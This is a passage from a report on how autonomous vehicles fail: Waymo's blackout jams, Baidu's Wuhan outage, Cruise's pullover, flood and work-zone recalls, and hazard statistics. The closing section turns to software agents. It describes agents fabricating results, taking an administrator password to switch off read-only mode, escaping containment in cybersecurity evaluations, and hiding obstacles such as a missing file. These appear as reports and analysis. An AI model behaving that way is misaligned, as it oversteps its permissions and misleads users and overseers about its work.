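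Cutting the number of requests can work as well as hiring more operators. If 40 of the 90 requests a minute concern dark signals, software that settles half of those without an operator reduces the total to 70, and without the feedback the backlog stops growing. This has the same effect as adding 20 operators. Waymo has taken this approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets its cars treat a dark signal as an ordinary power failure and send fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests.

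The order in which operators answer requests also matters. In pictures of the jams, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If five cars are stopped in a line, approving the fourth car's request doesn't help until the first car has moved. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Smith thinks this is hard to fix if a company treats each car as independent.

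Sam Gebler, who leads the San Francisco firefighters' union, has seen the same thing on the street. He told KQED that when the first car in a line can't determine what to do, the others "turn into paperweights".

### The failure in Wuhan

In San Francisco, the remote operators were available but overloaded. In Wuhan, Baidu's cars probably lost contact with the company's central systems altogether.

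On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police found no injuries and suspected a system failure. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) cites media reports that 100 or more cars stopped. Videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of them from behind.

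One passenger, Lu Guanggu, had his car stop on an elevated section of a ring road, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. After about half an hour, he heard a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. If it could still drive at that point, its sensors and driving software had probably not failed.

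Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, also thought that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, states as fact that losing the cloud connection triggered the cars' minimal-risk response, which was to stop where they were. That would fit what passengers described, but it isn't an official finding. City officials promised in April to publish the results of their investigation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that, by early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed.

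If the connection was the cause, more operators would not have helped. In the queue example, losing the connection would cut the number of requests cleared each minute from 70 to zero, and every car that needs an answer would wait until the connection returned. A second network might help, unless the fault is in the central computers that both networks connect to. Without a connection, the cars would have to find a safer place to stop by themselves, which Zhu said they should ideally be able to do.

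Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. China also paused new robotaxi permits for several months and lifted the pause by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go cars were back in some outlying districts in August but, according to FintecDaily, avoided the busy centre. Baidu or the authorities therefore seem to have narrowed the service's operating area first, and may have made other changes.

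### Cruise's pullover in 2023

Critics of both companies wanted the cars to leave the traffic lane. An earlier accident shows why that is not always the safer choice.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres). In a recall notice the following month, Cruise said its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic. Staying in the lane would have been much safer for her.

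California's motor vehicle department withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the allegation that Cruise paused the video before it showed the dragging. The company never regained permission to operate driverless cars in the state, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis.

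That August, Cruise's cars had already frozen at junctions and blocked emergency responders, and the department had persuaded the company to halve its fleet. Within two months, its cars had caused problems by stopping in the road and had also caused serious injury by trying to pull out of it. A car needs a reasonably accurate picture of its surroundings to choose well between stopping where it is and leaving the road, and a failed component or an unfamiliar scene has often made that picture inaccurate.

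### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The engineering body SAE International defines "minimal risk condition" in J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 4 system has to reach this condition by itself, while a Level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. A company that calls its robotaxis Level 4 is therefore claiming that they can handle their own failures.

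Smith has argued for four years that the definition of "minimal risk condition" should set a minimum level of safety that a stop must meet to qualify. He thinks the Waymo jams show why. If a car waiting for remote help keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition, he regards it as Level 4. If it just pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label. That label would be a problem for any robotaxi company, because a Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, and 70 operators can't be ready for 3,000 cars. Smith also regrets that the term may soon become "mitigated risk condition", a change that drafters of the UN rules have also considered. The new term could cover a stop that reduces a risk but doesn't make it small.

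A minimum standard could take at least two forms. The simplest would require cars to stop outside traffic lanes. Inspectors could check this easily, but no car can always do it, and a strict version would encourage the manoeuvre that injured the pedestrian in the Cruise case. China's new mandatory standard is less strict because it allows some stops in the lane after a severe failure.

Smith's comparison with a human driver suggests another form, in which a stop qualifies if a careful driver in the same position might have made it. This allows for exceptions but is harder to test, especially as human drivers also got stuck in San Francisco that evening. It also doesn't account for how many vehicles stop at once. A careful driver might well hesitate for a minute at a dark junction, but if a hundred cars from one company do so on the same few streets, the combined delay is much worse, even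 though each stop qualifies.

The argument for stopping is that a car that wrongly enters a junction can kill someone within seconds, whereas one that wrongly waits usually delays people by a few minutes. Waymo says its cars wait for confirmation to avoid entering a junction when they shouldn't. It also told KQED that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. Anyone who wants the cars to wait less would have to show that they would remain as safe.

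This argument is strong for a single car but weakens as more cars stop, because each extra stop can do more harm than the last. Drivers can steer around the first stopped car on a wide street, but another car stopped in the last open lane can hold up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Another problem with the defence is that waiting and guessing weren't the only options. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but could have done so at about 3 pm, when it was already recalling cars because of power cuts at its own facilities. It could also have told the cars about the blackout, as it now does. Both measures require someone to identify the shared cause, which one car at one junction can't easily detect.

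### Rules on stranded vehicles

California had begun to tighten its rules before the blackout. A 2024 law, AB 1777, required companies to run an emergency phone line and let officials order driverless cars out of an area. The detailed regulations followed on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation.

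According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), officials can electronically order autonomous vehicles to keep out of an emergency zone, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size or where, how fast and in what weather it operates.

The blackout shows how hard these limits are to meet. At the Grant Avenue fire, the city sent companies a message to avoid the area at 5:32 pm. Twenty-one minutes later, a dispatcher trying to get a Waymo moved was still on hold. At a hearing in March, Waymo had declined to commit to connecting such messages directly to its software. A two-minute limit leaves little time for a person to read each message and pass it on, so it may lead companies to connect the messages to their software anyway.

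Companies must now also report "immobilizations" to the state, including how long a car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were immobilized together. But the definition covers only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive away. More than 96% of Waymo's stoppages in the blackout would not count, however long the car was in the way, because the car eventually drove on. The Public Utilities Commission's definition does cover these stoppages, but Waymo has treated that data as confidential. San Francisco has asked the Commission to reject such confidentiality claims.

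It is harder to say whether companies are meeting the new requirements. On 4 July 2026, three days after the 30-second rule took effect, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show. Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped public shuttle buses, according to a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully served other major events, including World Cup matches. The jam shows that the rules had not yet kept a large fleet from blocking streets. Officials would have to check the call records to tell whether hotline answers were slow, because the jam isn't evidence of that.

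Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told the March hearing that even when firefighters reach a remote operator, the operator is sometimes unable to move the stalled car. First responders then have to move it themselves.

California's next law, SB 1246, deals with this more directly. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. Companies will have to send local technicians when emergency officials ask for them, and tell cities where their cars are during a fleet-wide failure. A company whose car blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under that rule, Waymo might not have been fined for the 40-minute ambulance delay, depending on when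 the dispatchers had asked for a technician.

An earlier version of the bill would have required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often the cars request help. The queue example supports this objection, since 70 operators are plenty for 50 requests a minute and too few for 90, regardless of fleet size. A ratio of one to three would require Waymo to have about 1,000 operators, nearly all of them idle on a normal day. But a company that plans from its average request rate will be short of operators in a major emergency.

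The final law instead requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, as CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarises it. This should help if the network is the bottleneck, but it would not have helped much in San Francisco if too few people were available to answer.

Other authorities have taken similar steps. Texas has introduced licensing and will require emergency response plans from robotaxi fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports that the federal regulator gave companies until the end of July to stop their cars from blocking first responders.

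China's draft mandatory safety standard for automated driving, completed in June 2026, requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, 凤凰网科技 reports. Of all these rules, this one most directly addresses what probably went wrong in Wuhan. It is also the hardest to meet, because the car has to choose a reasonable place to stop in a scene it may have been asking for help with.

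### Evidence that would help

Waymo probably already has the most useful data. Each time a car sent a confirmation request at a dark signal, an operator either approved the crossing or told the car to wait. If operators almost always approved, the checks added little safety, and dropping them in a blackout would have been the better policy.

Whether the waiting was justified depends on how often an unconfirmed crossing would lead to a crash. Suppose the cars had made all 7,000 crossings without asking anyone. At one crash per 100,000 crossings, the expected number of crashes that day would be 0.07, which is hard to treat as worse than a 40-minute ambulance delay. At one per 1,000, the expected number would be seven, and the waiting would look justified. Both rates are hypothetical. Records of how often operators refused a crossing would give a rough upper limit on the real rate, since not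 every refused crossing would have ended in a crash.

The other half of the comparison needs the time and place of every long stop, including those after which the car drove on. The city could match these with the routes of ambulances, fire engines and buses. It would also need to know how long human drivers blocked the same junctions, because a blackout delays ambulances even in a city without robotaxis.

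A company could test how its cars handle lost connections by cutting the remote link to a large group of empty cars at night, without warning the operators. It could then measure how many leave the traffic lanes by themselves and how long the rest stay there. San Francisco has asked regulators to require exercises of this kind, starting with tabletop exercises and moving to the road where a city requests it, with plans that grow with the size of the fleet.

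A drill with 100 cars would be closer to one test of a mass failure than to 100, because the cars run the same software and would lose the same link at the same moment. If one stops in a bad place, many others probably will too. Regulators would need several drills, with different causes of failure and on different streets, before they could rely on the results. They would also have to repeat the drills as the fleet grows, because a street that stays passable with five stopped cars may be blocked by fifty.

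## Can unfamiliar situations be foreseen?

Drills, operating limits and lifecycle analysis can address only failures that someone has thought of. Engineers who rely on these methods assume they can list most dangerous situations in advance, or learn about the rest from early incidents before many people get hurt. Critics think rare situations are too numerous to list and that new ones keep appearing. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) takes the critics' view of Waymo, whose cars in 15 US cities keep encountering situations they have "no script to handle".

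### What a clean record proves

Suppose the shuttle has a fixed probability p of a dangerous failure on each trip, and its trips are independent. The probability of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a shuttle completes 3,000 trips without a dangerous failure, engineers can use the *rule of three* to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 1 in 1,000 per trip. A shuttle that makes 40 trips a day could still have a dangerous failure about every 25 days.

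The rarer a harm is, the more evidence it takes to show that a system causes less of it. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars have a lower death rate, a company would need them to drive about 250 million miles without a death.

### How much remains unseen

The rule of three covers failures of any kind, but it doesn't show how many kinds of situation a fleet has yet to meet. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, does this with a simple count:

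probability that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of encounters in the log and n₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters, including 120 types that appeared only once, the next unusual encounter has about a 1.2% chance of being of a new type.

If we pick one encounter from the log at random, the chance that the rest of the log contains nothing like it is 120 in 10,000. The next encounter has almost the same chance of being unlike anything in the log. A fleet with 50 unusual encounters a day would therefore meet about four new types a week.

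Most of those would be harmless, and the estimate doesn't distinguish the dangerous ones. The estimate also depends on how people sort the log into types. If "pedestrian in a costume" is one type, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur isn't a new type once the fleet has encountered one dressed as a bear. Treating the two costumes as separate types raises n₁.

Koopman has argued that the number of rare types matters more than how often surprises happen overall. Two imaginary cities show why:

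| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of dangerous situation | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Dangerous encounters overall | One per 10,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| Kinds met in 10 million miles | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000 |
| Danger left after fixing those | Almost none | 99% |

Learning from incidents works very well in City A. In City B, engineers can fix every problem they meet and the cars will be hardly any safer, because the next problem is nearly always a different one. Both cities have the same total number of encounters, but the Good-Turing estimate is close to zero in City A and about 99% in City B.

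### When the conditions change

Both formulas assume that the future will resemble the log, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. The shuttle's 3,000 summer trips are no evidence about its first icy morning. Suppose 1% of next year's trips take place in conditions it has never met, where nothing is known about the failure rate. The upper bound then becomes:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

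That is 11 times the original bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of unfamiliar trips. Few new conditions would make every trip fail, but the clean record can't rule out one that does. Strictly speaking, a software update also resets the count, because the new version hasn't made any of those trips.

Similarly, the Good-Turing method can estimate how many existing types of situation a fleet hasn't met, but not how many new types will arise. A count of encounters from 2016 could not have predicted the rental electric scooters that spread through San Francisco in 2018.

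Companies also change the conditions their systems face when they expand. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). No number of miles on city streets could have shown how its cars would behave at a closed freeway lane.

### Water on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Four days later, the company decided to recall 3,791 automated driving systems. The filing describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

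Floods are foreseeable, and Waymo's developers had evidently foreseen them, since the software could recognise water that might be impassable. The mistake was in how the car responded. Waymo left the cause field in its filing blank, but the developers may have been reluctant to let the car stop in a fast lane because doing so is itself dangerous.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These restrictions were "additional", according to the filing, which suggests that the company already had some. Three weeks later, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under development. The advantage of limits is that a company can impose them within hours while its engineers work on the software.

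### The November storm

On 18 November, a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. Waymo, which was expecting the storm, said it had tracked it for hours and scaled back its operations, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

Some of the remaining cars got stuck anyway. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one stopped on Oak Street at about 10:20 am, in front of water spouting from a manhole, and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists another disabled car on Bayshore Boulevard. A passenger elsewhere in the city wrote that he had spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over more than ten times. He could no longer reach Waymo's support line and guessed that too many people were calling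 it. That would be the same kind of overload as in the December 2025 blackout. Waymo paused its service shortly after 11 am.

The car in April drove into water it should have avoided, while the one on Oak Street stopped at water that other drivers were apparently getting through. Making the software more cautious would make the first error less likely and the second more likely. To avoid both, a car has to estimate the depth of the water, but its sensors mostly detect the surface. People also find depth hard to judge. At about the same time, firefighters rescued two people whose cars had got stuck in floodwater.

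Waymo had foreseen this hazard too, but its precautions were too weak or too late. Running fewer cars reduces the number that can get stuck, but each remaining car is exposed to the same flooding. The company doesn't seem to have published how many cars it withdrew or what would have triggered a full pause, so outsiders can't tell whether its plan was poor or the storm was worse than forecast.

Waymo acted earlier the next time. According to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026), it paused all service in San Francisco at 4 am on 23 November, ahead of more storms. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the pause covered the wider region.

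This supports the defenders of operating limits on one point. Nobody had to predict that a manhole would overflow on Oak Street, because a forecast of heavy rain was enough. A broad category can cover thousands of situations that no one could list one by one. But the limit also excludes many trips that would have gone well, and the November pause had no end date.

### Closed freeway lanes

Road works are even easier to foresee than floods, because highway agencies schedule them. Waymo's cars still drove into closed freeway lanes repeatedly in 2026. The table draws on Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the spring and summer, and on news reports for the autumn:

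| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned work zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Its cars begin to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again, and a car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic |
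| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California's freeway ban takes effect |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall |

After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. In May, a different version of the problem appeared, in which cars either didn't recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June software was meant to correct both faults, and it also made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help.

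Learning from incidents is supposed to work this way, but it wasn't enough. Popa reports that California's motor vehicle department said the cars had kept entering work zones "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions". The ban remains until Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo has also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

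The November update was no more effective at first. Waymo intended it to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three cars entered such lanes a few days later (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and as of late November its only remedy was to keep them off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

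Waymo attributes the closed-lane incidents to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Closed lanes are common, but a particular arrangement of cones, traffic and other hazards may be unusual. As with the bears and dinosaurs, whether the situation was new depends on how narrowly it is defined. But the company knew by April that its cars could enter work zones, so it had foreseen the hazard by the autumn and still mishandled it.

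The counts don't show whether the June software helped. There were 13 incursions in the spring incidents and 11 in the autumn ones, but Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of freeway miles or closures for the spring count. The cars may have passed far more closures safely in the autumn.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. But with only 11 incursions, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per incursion is 24% (the rule of three gives a rougher estimate of 3/11, or 27%), so the record is compatible with a collision in nearly one incursion in four. The true bound is probably higher, because the incursions were not independent.

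### Familiar hazards in new combinations

Waymo's other November recall concerns a situation similar to the shuttle's encounter with a police officer at a red light. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions at a junction, but something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

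An engineer listing hazards would probably include an officer directing traffic and would certainly include an obstructed view. The accident involved both, so in the terms used for the shuttle, the situation was unusual and the car briefly lost part of its sensor coverage. A list of 100 hazards has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. As with the hospital's STPA, analysts could examine only a few of them.

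Waymo's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. It then mentions features that keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles. One sensible rule may have overridden another, much as the freeway cars gave other hazards priority over the cones.

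It is also unclear how well that recall worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes the agency's inquiry, which began on 6 November 2026 and covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the new software, so the update didn't eliminate the problem. It may still have made incidents less frequent, since the fleet had probably driven many more miles in the nearly one year after the update than before it.

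The main problem in all these cases was the response to a known kind of hazard, sometimes in a new combination, so they give little support to the idea that the dangers are mostly unimaginable. However, recalls are a biased sample, because regulators and companies act when a problem recurs or when one event clearly reveals a general defect. A thousand strange incidents that each happened once would probably lead to few recalls, so the public record could look much the same in City A and City B.

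### Checklists and scenario catalogues

Engineers can search for hazards systematically instead of waiting for incidents. Chemical engineers developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), in which a team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with the properties of a process. For each combination, such as "no flow" or "more pressure", the team asks what could cause it and what would follow.

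The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* applies the method to computer vision. Oliver Zendel and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology introduced it in 2015. The first 131 entries all concern light sources, and combine about 20 guide words with properties such as number, position and colour spectrum. For example:

| Guide word and property | Meaning | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| "No", number | There is no light | The software treats sensor noise as an image |
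| "As well as", number | Mirrors create apparent extra lights | The software detects more lights than exist |
| "In front of", position | The light source is in the camera's view | Part of the image is overexposed |
| "Behind", position | The light source is behind the camera | The software misses transparent objects |

The method helps a team think of things it might otherwise miss. A driver would complain about sun in the eyes, but few would worry about sun from behind. The "in front of" entry also describes the glare in some of the Tesla crashes, so a team using the list would have had to consider it.

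The checklist also includes entries of little practical use. For example, combining "faster" with "position" gives relativistic effects from a rapidly moving light source, which no shuttle will encounter. Five of the first 131 entries have "MISSING" in place of a meaning, so people still have to fill in the gaps that a systematic method finds.

The checklist doesn't record whether a listed risk has ever caused a real failure, so it can't show what share of real failures it covers. Waymo's recalls suggest that even complete coverage of vision problems would miss many failures. In April the car had already detected the water, so a list of ways images can go wrong would not have helped its developers see that driving on was a mistake. The checklist might have helped more with the hidden police officer, or with the work zones that the software failed to recognise.

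*Scenario catalogues* describe traffic situations instead of image problems. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association derives 24 basic motorway scenarios by combining three kinds of road section, two manoeuvres by the automated car and four by other vehicles:

3 × 2 × 4 = 24

Engineers then vary the speeds and distances within each scenario. The set is complete by construction, but only for the properties used to build it. These 24 scenarios describe how other vehicles move, so they don't include a row of stationary cones. The association's framework covers perception and vehicle control problems separately.

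Some catalogues have figures for coverage. In *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (2007), Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa sorted US crashes into 37 scenarios, which account for nearly all police-reported crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. But they based the scenarios on crashes that had already happened, so the high coverage is not a successful prediction. Broad categories also make high coverage easy. "Vehicle runs off the road" can include crashes caused by an icy bend or by a driver falling asleep, which call for different remedies. The crashes also involved human drivers, so the scenarios may miss errors that people rarely make, such as driving between cones into a closed lane because they have given another hazard priority.

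### Waymo's crash rates

Supporters of robotaxis can argue that a company doesn't need to foresee every situation if its cars are much safer than human drivers. Rivers reports that Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Its earlier figure for San Francisco was 88%. A 2025 paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles.

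Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had two. That would be a 95% reduction, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 82% to 99%.

Another objection is that Waymo leaves the worst conditions to human drivers when it pauses for a storm, which could make the comparison unfair, but probably not by much. If a tenth of human drivers' serious crashes happened in conditions Waymo avoids, excluding those crashes would lower Waymo's reduction from 95% to about 94%. The choice of roads and how researchers adjust for unreported crashes could matter more.

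The crash rate is harder to extend to new conditions. Kusano and colleagues compared driving on ordinary streets, so their result has little bearing on freeway work zones. The crash rate also leaves out events without a collision, such as the 11 incursions in the autumn or a car blocking the only passable lane in a flood. An average over all road users can also hide a risk that falls mainly on one group. A passenger may be much safer in a Waymo than in an ordinary taxi, while a road worker behind the cones is in more danger.

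The recalls don't refute Waymo's crash rates either. Human drivers also enter work zones and floodwater, sometimes while drunk or looking at a phone. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still repeatedly make mistakes that a sober, attentive driver would avoid. Comparing the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers measures how much harm the cars have done so far, but not how well their makers can foresee the next hazard.

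### Measuring foresight

Engineers could test their foresight by recording their predictions before deployment. Before Waymo enters a new city, for example, its engineers could list every hazard they expect there and deposit the sealed list with a regulator. A year later, independent reviewers would compare the list with the incidents that occurred. If the list covered 45 of 50 incidents, the engineers would have foreseen 90% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. The reviewers would need to agree beforehand on how specific an entry has to be, because "unexpected object on the road" would match almost anything.

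The reviewers should also record whether the planned response to each incident on the list worked. A company that foresees 90% of hazards but mishandles half of them needs better software or stricter limits more than a longer list of hazards.

The fleet's logs could show whether it operates in something like City A or City B. A company could publish a Good-Turing estimate for each city every month, counting only encounters that required a sudden manoeuvre or a remote operator. A steady fall in the estimate would support the view that engineers can learn most hazards from experience, while an estimate that stayed high after millions of miles would support the critics. The estimate would be most informative in the first winter or the first month on freeways, when a sharp rise would show how little the earlier experience carried over.

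The number of closed lanes that the cars passed correctly is missing. Eleven incursions among 1,000 closures would be terrible, but 11 among a million might compare well with human drivers. Waymo could count closures from its recordings and highway agencies' schedules, although it would have to check by hand for those its software missed. To show with 95% confidence that a new version enters fewer than 1 in 10,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need about 30,000 closures without an incursion. Simulated and staged closures could make up part of that total if their layouts vary as much as real ones.

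## Do these methods work for general-purpose models and software agents?

Waymo can count the closed lanes its cars pass because the cars have one job, driving. A general-purpose model does many jobs. A company might use the same model to summarise contracts and, as a software agent, to issue refunds through tools that another company changed last week. The four approaches developed around machines with a fixed task. Engineers can duplicate a shuttle's cameras, train its model to handle missing lidar data, keep it to one route and analyse that route's hazards, but a software agent has no close equivalent of a route.

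### What an agent depends on

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and the results so far, requests a tool call, such as a search or a database update, and reads what comes back. The *harness*, which is ordinary software, passes on each request and each result, so it can also block them. Most of these parts can go missing or deliver something plausible but wrong:

| Component | Missing or late | Plausible but wrong |
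|---|---|---|
| Model service | The request times out | A weaker model answers |
| Tool | The database returns an error | A search ignores a filter and returns too many results |
| File | The price list isn't in the folder | The folder holds last year's price list |
| Memory | Notes from the last session are gone | The notes describe an order the customer has since cancelled |
| Permission | Access expires halfway through the task | Old access still works after an administrator withdrew it |

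A shuttle with a blinded camera can do little except slow down or stop. When a tool fails, a software agent has more choices. It can stop and report the problem, retry, use another tool, invent the result, or work around the failure in a way nobody approved. The same skill helps a model find both legitimate substitutes and illegitimate workarounds.

### A database the agent can't change

Suppose a customer of an online shop has moved house and asks the shop's software agent to change the address on an order that leaves the warehouse at 6 pm. The agent finds the order, but its update returns an error because technicians have made the database read-only while they copy it to a new server.

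| Response | What the agent does | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | Tells the customer and the warehouse that the address hasn't changed, and why | Yes, if someone reads the message before 6 pm |
| Retry | Tries again every ten minutes until 5 pm | Yes, with a limit and a report if it fails |
| Substitute | Adds the change to a queue that warehouse staff check before dispatch | Yes, if the shop has approved the queue and the agent describes the change as pending |
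| Invent | Confirms the new address to the customer | No |
| Work around | Finds an administrator's password in a settings file and switches read-only mode off | No, even if the update succeeds |

The workaround can appear to succeed, but if the technicians have already copied that part of the database, the agent's change exists only on the old server and disappears when they switch to the new one.

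Retrying is harmless here because setting an address twice has the same effect as setting it once, but refunding £20 twice pays out £40. Timeouts are harder to handle than errors because the agent can't tell whether the update went through before the connection dropped. It should read the record before trying again, or attach a unique number to the request so that the database ignores duplicates. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), a harness that sent every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

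Stopping can also be unsafe. If the agent cancelled the old delivery before it tried and failed to save the new address, stopping leaves the order with no delivery. Engineers can give an agent something like a minimal risk condition by arranging the steps so that the order is still valid after each one.

OpenAI describes a sensible approach for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its coding agent, where the model can ask a question, continue work that doesn't depend on the answer, and wait for a reply before consequential decisions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites cybersecurity evaluations in which agents used unapproved workarounds to get past their containment and affected real systems.

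### Obstacles that go unreported

An agent can respect every limit and still mislead its user by leaving something out. Suppose it has to add up twelve monthly sales files, but the March file is missing. If it adds up the other eleven and presents the total as the year's sales, it has broken no access rule, but the total is wrong and the user can't tell that from the answer.

OpenAI appears to test its models for this problem. Its safety update *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has sections headed "Blocker Deception" and "Broken Search Tool", and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also has one on blocker deception.

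A company could instruct its agent to list every obstacle it met. This is easy to do, but the company would have to test whether the agent follows the instruction, and test again whenever the model changes. The company could also use a few lines of ordinary code, rather than the model, to attach the harness's existing record of every failed call to the agent's answer. A shuttle's software can similarly report missing lidar frames while the model keeps driving.

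### Tools that fail openly

Recent models cope fairly well with failures that announce themselves. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They then repeated the tasks while injecting faults such as timeouts and login errors with a probability of 20%, and scored each model like this:

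fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults (at most 1)

An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 76% with faults scores 0.95. Most models scored close to the maximum, both on this measure and in a separate test with changed interfaces, such as renamed parameters and different date formats. Surprisingly, many were more sensitive to a harmless rewording of the request.

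*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) gives a less favourable picture. Randomly rejecting 10% of tool calls noticeably lowered performance at every level of difficulty, and rejecting 30% lowered it further. The two studies used different tasks and models, and part of the explanation may be how many calls a task needs and whether the agent retries. If a task takes 20 calls and each fails independently 10% of the time, all 20 succeed at the first attempt in only 12% of runs. With one retry per call, the figure rises to 82%:

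0.9^20 = 12%

(1 − 0.1²)^20 = 82%

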